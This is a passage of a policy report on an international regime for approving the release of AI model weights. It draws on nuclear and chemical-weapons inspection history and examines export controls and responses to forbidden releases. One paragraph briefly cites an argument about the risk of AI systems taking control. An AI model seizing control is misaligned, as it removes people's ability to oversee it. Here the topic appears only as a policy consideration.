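If each of ten regulators wrongly approves 5% of unsafe models, a developer that can apply to all ten has a 40% chance of getting an unsafe model approved (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring approval from two regulators chosen by lot reduces that chance to 0.25% (0.05²), but almost doubles the number of safe models that fail to get approval. In practice, regulators that use the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the 40% figure too high and the 0.25% figure too low.

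Aviation rules limit regulator shopping by assigning each aircraft to its state of design. A treaty could likewise assign a model to the country where the developer had its main research staff when training began. This would prevent a company from avoiding its regulator by opening a small office abroad just before a release. The company could still move its whole research team, but that is slow and expensive.

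Assigning a regulator does not help if it is lenient, so the treaty could add a second regulator chosen by lot. If the home regulator wrongly approved half of all dangerous models, a careful second regulator with a 5% error rate would reduce a dangerous model's chance of approval from 50% to 2.5%. The second regulator should run its own tests, since checking only the paperwork would miss the problem that investigators found with the 737 MAX.

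Members could also recognise each other's refusals. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy in agreements on exports of sensitive technology, which stops buyers from shopping around for a willing supplier. Under a similar rule for weights, a developer would have to disclose any earlier refusal, and other members would have to consult the regulator that refused before approving the same model. The rule should also cover slightly altered versions, or a developer could make a trivial change and apply again.

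Where several institutes have tested a model, the highest valid score should normally count, because a low score may only mean that the testers gave up early, used poor instructions or had a broken test environment. Under this rule, a regulator that wanted to approve a model would gain nothing by testing it carelessly, as long as another institute tested it properly. However, random variation would push some safe models over the threshold, so a joint team should repeat the tests when scores are close to it.

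An international auditor could test a random sample of recently approved models and compare its results with those of the national regulators. This would reveal more than checking whether a country has the right laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, similarly assesses whether authorities enforce their rules effectively. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much this reduced money laundering.

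If a regulator repeatedly missed dangerous abilities, members could stop recognising its approvals until it improved. They could do this to a small country with little harm to themselves, but suspending the United States or China would be much harder because members depend on those countries' models, chips and markets. Trager and colleagues warn that the trade bans could break down if even a few important markets left.

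## What the record of nuclear and chemical inspectorates shows

Efforts to control nuclear and chemical weapons offer the best evidence of how an international authority over a dangerous technology might work. In 1946 governments considered an agency that would own or license the world's nuclear plants, but could not agree on it. They later created two inspectorates with narrower powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

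### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, offered to give them up in exchange for international control. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, such as producing plutonium, and would license and inspect safer activities, such as running research reactors. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because its staff would need to know more than anyone else to recognise misuse.

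Baruch expected ownership to simplify inspection. If only the authority could lawfully run a plutonium plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to prove what it was for. Requiring a license to release model weights above a threshold would have the same advantage, because releasing them without approval would be a breach whatever the developer intended.

Baruch also thought a country could build a bomb within a year of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left little time for debate. He therefore insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. His plan drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, that report had deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

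The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should act first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs, and much of its knowledge, until the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while it still had no bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban later. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and tested its first bomb in 1949.

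In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and American officials had lost most of their hope in the plan by mid-1946. A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved it. They also find some encouragement in the episode, because a proposal that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

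A release treaty would face a milder version of the dispute over who moves first. A country that trails in closed models but leads in open-weight ones would have to stop publishing its best work while its rival kept a more capable model. It would help to start both countries' obligations on the same day and to give the trailing country's defenders access to the leader's models. But Baruch's authority would have asked governments to hand over their most powerful technology, and an agency that only controlled publication would not. His failure is therefore a stronger argument against MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly on frontier development, than against a release agency.

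### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has much less power than Baruch wanted. It does not own or license national nuclear plants, and its safety standards are recommendations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They also let the IAEA check their compliance through accounting, monitoring and inspections, which are called nuclear safeguards and are unrelated to the safeguards inside an AI model.

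The process has five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Each facility measures its stock and reports what came in, what went out and what remains.
3. Inspectors visit to count items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
4. IAEA analysts compare all this with other information, such as satellite images and trade data. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, can find by majority vote that the state has broken its agreement.
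5. The Board reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting in the second step rests on a simple equation for "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = (B + I) - (O + E)$$

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 104.6 kg. Then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, which could be due to measurement error or theft. In a very large plant, measurement errors can hide the loss of enough plutonium to make a bomb. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras and seals in such plants.

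Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb. They aim to detect a loss sooner when the material could be turned into a weapon more quickly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
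| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Nuclear safeguards rely on material accounting and timely detection, neither of which works for model weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A bomb also takes time to build, whereas users can run many models within minutes of downloading them, so an inspection after publication would come too late.

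The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. More than a third of that pays for safeguards at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A release agency that tested 60 models a year would have far fewer things to inspect, though it would have to keep updating its tests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the countries with the most dangerous technology from mandatory inspections. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which tested nuclear weapons before 1967, accept inspections only at civilian facilities they volunteer. A treaty on releasing model weights with a similar exemption would be almost useless, since the United States and China develop most of the strongest models.

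### Undeclared programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Early inspections mostly checked what a state had declared. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the regular inspectors had no right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying enrichment equipment. The next month, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement.

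The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can swab surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline.

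A release agency that examined only the models developers submitted would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where nuclear inspectors examined only the sites the government had declared. The agency would need to know about highly capable models before anyone applied to release them, which would require some monitoring of developers.

North Korea was the first state to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, in a single operation. IAEA laboratories found signs of several operations in the samples they analysed, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in April.

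The Council did not impose sanctions, and the United States negotiated instead. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production while IAEA inspectors watched. The freeze lasted until December 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had been right about the plutonium, and the freeze they monitored delayed production for eight years, but they could not keep North Korea in the treaty.

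The treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice, which is about as long as the 93-day lag between the best closed and open-weight models. If a release treaty had the same rule, a state could announce its withdrawal and lawfully publish a near-frontier model soon afterwards. The release treaty could instead require a year's notice and keep the prohibition in force for any model trained during membership. A government determined to publish might ignore both rules, but other members would then have a clear legal basis for punishing it.

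In Syria, inspectors arrived too late. Israel bombed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in September 2007, and Syria soon cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria let the IAEA visit once, in June 2008, when inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and then refused further access to the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which did nothing because Russia and China opposed action. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. The *EU Statement* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomes their efforts to resolve the remaining questions.

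The evidence is easier to preserve with a published model, because anyone can save the file and the publisher cannot clear it away as Syria cleared the ruins. Investigators may still need access to the developer to find out who approved the release and whether officials knew what the model could do.

### Iran

Iran's case shows most clearly how inspections depend on politics. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA investigated, and its Board found Iran in breach in September 2005. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the group revealed the plant.

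Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted much closer inspection, and other countries lifted sanctions. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) treats this as a case of an inspectorate supporting a political deal that it could not have made or enforced by itself. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits.

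On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. As of November 2026 no inspector has seen the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

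The bombing badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but left the inspectors with less information. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). They stopped all visits when fighting resumed in February 2026. In June the IAEA (2026) told its Board that visits had restarted in late spring, but only at the Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy 2026) reports that Bushehr was also the only site they inspected in the following quarter.

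The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of the material's location that inspectors maintain through visits, seals and cameras.

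Inspectors could recover much of that record if Iran let them find and weigh the uranium. They could not do the same for a secret AI model, because if an agency lost sight of a stored copy of the weights for one afternoon, no later inspection could prove that nobody had copied it. This is another reason to let developers keep their weights and to avoid a system that depends on watching every copy.

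Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Other governments accuse Iran of stalling, but any state might worry that information gathered by inspectors could be used to choose targets. The treaty draft from Scher and colleagues would give AI inspectors the locations of large data centres and, as a last resort, allow members to attack them. Governments may be less willing to declare those locations if the same treaty permits strikes. A treaty on releasing model weights could reduce this problem by limiting penalties to sanctions and lost market access.

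Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, reported in September that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill. Members of parliament were still debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

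The 2015 agreement included a way around the veto. If a party complained that Iran was seriously violating the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote to restore the sanctions, but could not use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. A release treaty could use a similar default to trigger the automatic trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose.

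### Where nuclear inspections succeeded

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) criticises the nuclear analogy but calls the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the 1980s. According to the paper, which predates the 2025 attacks on Iran, the agency helped to reverse most of the violations it discovered, with North Korea as the exception. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections deserve some of the credit, along with military alliances, the cost of a bomb and pressure from the superpowers.

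Inspectors are most effective when a government wants to prove that it is complying. South Africa built six atomic bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It disclosed the programme in 1993 and opened its sites and records to the IAEA, which found no sign that it had kept any material back. Few governments would have believed South Africa without those inspections. In the same way, a release agency could help the United States and China show each other that they were keeping an agreement they both wanted.

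An accurate finding can still have little effect. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own searches later confirmed the finding.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for every member, including the great powers. The OPCW checks that members destroy their stocks and inspects chemical plants that could make new weapons. It is smaller than the IAEA, with about 500 staff and an annual budget of less than €100 million.

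The OPCW has a stronger power to look for undeclared activity. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. A release agency would need a similar default, so that a suspected state could not block an inspection with the support of only a few allies. But no member had used the power by the end of 2024. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state can respond with one of its own. A release treaty should let the agency's staff start an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

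The OPCW's greatest success is the destruction of declared stocks. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia, which had the largest stock at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States finished last. These governments had decided they no longer needed the weapons, and inspections assured each that the others were destroying theirs too.

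Syria's decision was less voluntary. It joined in 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed by June 2014, during a civil war. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

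Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. The OPCW has raised 26 issues with it since 2014 and had resolved only seven by February 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Chemical attacks also continued. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, UN and OPCW investigators concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands. Syria and Russia denied this.

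In November 2017, Russia protected Syria by vetoing the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team's mandate in the Security Council. The team had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a decision that no state could veto. The new OPCW team's first report, in April 2020, attributed two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack to the Syrian air force. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, stresses that the report named the military force responsible rather than only confirming that chemicals had been used.

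The penalty did not come until four years after Khan Shaykhun. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office until it did so, the Oman Observer reported. According to Newsday, no member had received this punishment before. The suspension did not make Assad disclose anything.

Inspectors got proper access in Syria only after Assad's government fell. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights through a decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to the Qatari foreign ministry's *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's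 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). These were the first weapons Syria had destroyed in this way since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The OPCW's persistence succeeded because the bombs were still there to destroy. An agency regulating the release of model weights could not count on a later government to repair the damage. But it could separate the finding from the punishment, as OPCW members did. A majority of its members could decide that a state had allowed a forbidden release and publish the evidence, and members could then impose their own penalties without waiting for the Security Council.

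A great power is harder to discipline. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW later found a riot-control agent, which the convention forbids in warfare, in samples from the front, but did not say who had used it. Wasil notes that, as of November 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the American allegations. Russia had already lost its seat on the Executive Council in a members' vote in November 2023. It failed to regain one in November 2026, when Estonia and Poland took the two seats open to eastern Europe, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Russia's representative complained that countries with shared military interests would hold more than a third of the council.

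Russia lost influence and some prestige when it lost its seat on the council, but it was not forced to admit inspectors to the front. The loss may have made it less willing to accept the council's decisions. A release agency that removed the United States or China from its board after a breach would face the same problem, and would need that country's cooperation before the next release.

### Whether nuclear methods can work on software

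Afina and Lewis argue that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI. A state cannot build a bomb without rare materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. They prefer other precedents, such as staged approval by a body like the FDA and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that verifying limits on AI would probably disrupt industry more.

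They are right about material accounting, as the example of the copied file shows. But material accounting did not give the first warning in most of the nuclear cases. An opposition group exposed Natanz, Israel's attack drew attention to the Syrian reactor, and inspectors with special powers uncovered the full Iraqi programme after a war. North Korea is the main exception, because laboratory measurements contradicted its declaration. The IAEA needs many sources of information even though plutonium is easy to measure.

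*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) therefore examines 24 of the agency's tools individually instead of asking whether the whole institution would suit AI. It finds that several do not depend on measuring nuclear material, and it discusses three in detail. The last column of the table gives possible uses of these three for a release agency, which the study does not cover.

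| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's feasibility rating | Use to a release agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collect news, research papers, company announcements and leaks about models | High | Spot planned releases and compare them with applications |
| Voluntary reports by states | Developers disclose test results, misuse and outside audits | Medium | Get early notice and know which models to test first |
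| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an international body with legal powers | Learn who could train or host very large models |

The IAEA's database is an example of the first tool. Twice a day, software searches for keywords and adds new articles, photos and videos, labels each by country and facility, and estimates its relevance. Analysts then correct the labels and discard what they don't need, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. It could pick up advance notice of a release, such as the notice Moonshot gave for Kimi K3.

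The hardware list also partly addresses Afina and Lewis's objection, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But inspectors could learn little from a list of chips about which files a company has stored, and nothing about whether a model is safe to publish. The list would be more useful for a treaty on training than for one on release.

The IAEA gets most of its confidence from comparing sources that a state would find hard to falsify together. Krawec recommends the same approach for AI, comparing public information, voluntary disclosures, and outside inspections or measurements. A release agency could compare a developer's application with its public announcements, its computing purchases, and the agency's own tests. But Krawec acknowledges that public information is always incomplete. If a developer trained a model in secret and published it without notice, the model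 would appear in a database of public information only after attackers could download it.

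## Detecting and answering a forbidden release

Finding a published model is easy, because people notice a strong new release within hours and anyone can download it for testing. But by then it is too late to prevent copying. If each weight takes half a byte, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in roughly three hours. The MIRI draft treaty gives a state suspected of a breach 36 hours just to acknowledge the complaint.

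To stop a release, an agency has to learn in advance that a developer has a model the rule covers and that the developer is about to publish it. The second is much harder to discover.

### Warning before a release

The easiest way to get warning of a release is to require developers to give notice, as Moonshot in effect did voluntarily eleven days before releasing Kimi K3. The requirement helps even with developers who plan a forbidden release and won't file, because failing to file is itself a breach and is easier to prove than a disputed claim about what the model can do.

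Inspectors can learn more by visiting a developer, where they can test stored models, read training records and compare the results with what the developer reported. But a visit shows only what is there that day, and the developer can keep a second copy elsewhere. Inspectors may also find no evidence of a plan to publish, since a company can decide to release a model and upload it on the same day.

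Monitoring large computing facilities reveals who could have trained a covered model. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, or four months for 10²⁵. A monitor could notice a four-month run in time to ask questions. It would be much less likely to notice someone improving an existing model. Further training with 10²³ operations would take 16 chips about ten weeks, and a cluster that small falls just outside the monitoring rules in the MIRI draft. Monitoring also doesn't show whether a developer will publish the weights, because uploading a file takes almost no computing.

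Cloud companies could do some of this monitoring. The United States proposed making them report large training runs by foreign customers, but the proposal never took effect. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), warned cloud companies that they might share responsibility if they helped a foreign-owned customer train an advanced closed model that then left the country without a licence. They were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, but the customer could lie.

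Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for training, which needs buildings, chips and electricity. For a release of weights, the best evidence may come from employees, who know what a model can do and what the company plans to do with it. A treaty should give them a confidential way to contact the agency and protect them from retaliation.

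### How a rule can fail

Someone could post the weights anonymously, making the model available to everyone without revealing whom to punish. If developers had registered the hashes of their models, investigators could identify an exact copy immediately, but not an altered one. They could also compare the model's structure and answers with those of known models. Records from computing facilities would help too, since only a few organisations can train a model near the frontier.

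Theft and leaks can defeat a ban on release even if the developer obeys it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. A treaty therefore needs security standards for models that developers withhold, and a duty to report thefts within a day or so. Penalties should be much lighter for a state that reports promptly. Otherwise governments will keep quiet, and defenders will lose time to prepare.

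A model can also pass its tests and become dangerous later, as users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it further. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to account for further training by including any fine-tuning in the total training compute used to decide whether a model was covered, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). This can work for one company's closed model, but nobody can keep such a count for a popular open-weight one. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

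A safety margin is more practical. Suppose the red line is a score of 60 on a hacking test, and earlier models gained about 10 points in the year after release. Developers could then publish only models that score below 50. The margin would also block some models that would never have reached 60, so the agency should revise it as evidence accumulates.

Another developer might imitate a closed model through distillation, which takes less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubts that distillation explains all of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and cites an OpenAI official and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who are also sceptical.

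Closed developers can look for suspicious patterns of use, such as many linked accounts asking similar questions. These patterns may reveal copying, but not whether the copier intends to publish. Banning distillation would also be difficult. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that technology companies, in the open letter that Microsoft published, called it a technique that every major laboratory uses. A release rule can avoid this dispute if it depends only on what the finished model can do, not on how the developer made it.

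Finally, a state may deny responsibility by claiming that the model is harmless, that the developer acted without permission, or that the developer works in another country. The first claim is easier to check than most claims in arms control, because any institute can download the model and repeat the tests. Checking the others requires records and witnesses that the state may control.

One solution is to hold each state responsible for models trained on its territory, whether or not it approved their release. The state could reduce its penalty by reporting the breach and giving investigators access. This rule is harsh on a government when a developer's weights really were stolen, but a rule that required proof of official approval would be very easy to evade.

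### Responses after publication

Nobody can recall released weights, but a response can still make the model harder to use, punish the developer, or protect potential victims.

| Response | Whom it reaches | Whom it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosting sites | People who rely on well-known download sites | Anyone who has a copy or can get one from another user |
| Duties on cloud providers | People who rent computers to run large models | Owners of suitable hardware, and customers of providers outside the treaty |
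| Chip controls | Developers who need chips for their next model | People running the published model on chips they already have |
| Sanctions | Developers with foreign customers, suppliers or banks | Anonymous publishers, and developers their own government supports |
| Liability | Companies with assets a court can seize | Anonymous or bankrupt publishers, and most foreign ones |
| Defensive patching | Everyone who installs the patch, whoever attacks them | Owners of equipment that nobody updates, and victims of biological attacks |

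Hosting sites can start removing forbidden weights within hours if they have agreed to do so in advance. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a model outlawed in the United States would not necessarily be easy to get. People usually download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these companies. The article compares such a ban to gun bans, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

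The comparison is fair for unskilled attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to find. State agencies and organised criminals would probably have a copy before the sites acted. Hosts would also have trouble recognising altered versions. Even the companies behind Microsoft's letter, which oppose a ban, concede that such versions are difficult to trace.

Duties on cloud providers would mostly affect users of the largest models, because some smaller models can run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A company that sells access to a model it hosts knows which model that is and can stop offering it. A company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers are running, and would have to inspect their files to find out. Businesses that rent machines to keep their data private would object strongly.

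Chip controls cannot affect a model that a developer has already trained, but the threat of losing chips could deter the developer from publishing it. The threat weakens as the developer's own country learns to make good chips. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that export controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A treaty penalty only has to leave the developer worse off than if it had complied, so delay may be enough, provided the supplier has not already cut the developer off for other reasons.

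Sanctions can also reduce a developer's income. In July 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies and add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face American export restrictions. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese laboratories the year before, which would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

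A ban on using the released weights could hurt defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems, it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Uren. If American law had forbidden Hugging Face to use the model, it would have lost a useful tool, while criminals could have kept using it. After a forbidden release, governments should cut off the developer's sales and access to chips, but let vetted defenders keep using the weights.

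Liability would make the developer pay for the harm, but a victim would have to show which model the attacker used and that the attack would not have happened without it. This is difficult when the attacker runs a private copy, because the developer has no record of its use. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that companies hosting open-weight models may offer their customers contractual protections, but a hospital attacked by a stranger has no contract with anyone involved. The damage could also exceed the developer's assets; if an attack cost $5 billion and the developer was worth $1 billion, victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available, and an insurer might refuse to cover a reckless release.

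Patching is the only response in the table that protects people from attackers who already have the model. It works best if preparation begins before the release. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that if closed AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, but open-weight ones are dangerous, the closed systems' lead of about six months will give them time to warn people and prepare. He is discussing the risk of AI taking control, but the same lead helps defend against ordinary cyberattacks. An agency could use it to keep a list of the software most at risk and arrange for defenders to use strong closed models without the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face. It should also tell defenders about dangerous abilities it finds in models it refuses to approve, in case those models leak.

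### Export controls and published weights

A government that wants to control model weights may first turn to export law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The United States tried this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

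According to Lawfare, this was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that businesses anywhere could download it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The paper probably overstates the similarity, since GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model from February in AISI's cyber tests. But customers who had lost access to both of Anthropic's best models without warning had good reason to want a model that no government could switch off.

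The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that Commerce had consistently said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The June order treated access to a hosted model as an export anyway.

American export rules are much weaker against open weights. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, the controls do not apply to software or technology that someone has published without restrictions on further sharing, for example by posting it on a public website. A company could therefore need a licence to send controlled weights to one foreign laboratory but not to post them publicly. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5, Commerce would probably have lost its authority over the weights.

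The AI Diffusion Rule kept this exemption. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, since controlling those would have achieved little. Each strong open release could therefore free more closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it.

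Two exceptions show that export law can cover published files. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication unless it meets certain conditions. A printed book of its source code is exempt, but an electronic copy of the same code may not be. The other exception covers files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even if they have been posted online. A similar exception could cover the weights of models above a capability threshold.

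Such an exception would effectively require permission to publish, because a developer cannot control who downloads a public file. A separate Just Security article on software export bans warns that developers would have to check their customers' identities, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. The rule would also have to survive in court. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any American licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to count as speech. These could include short deadlines, published criteria and quick access to a judge.

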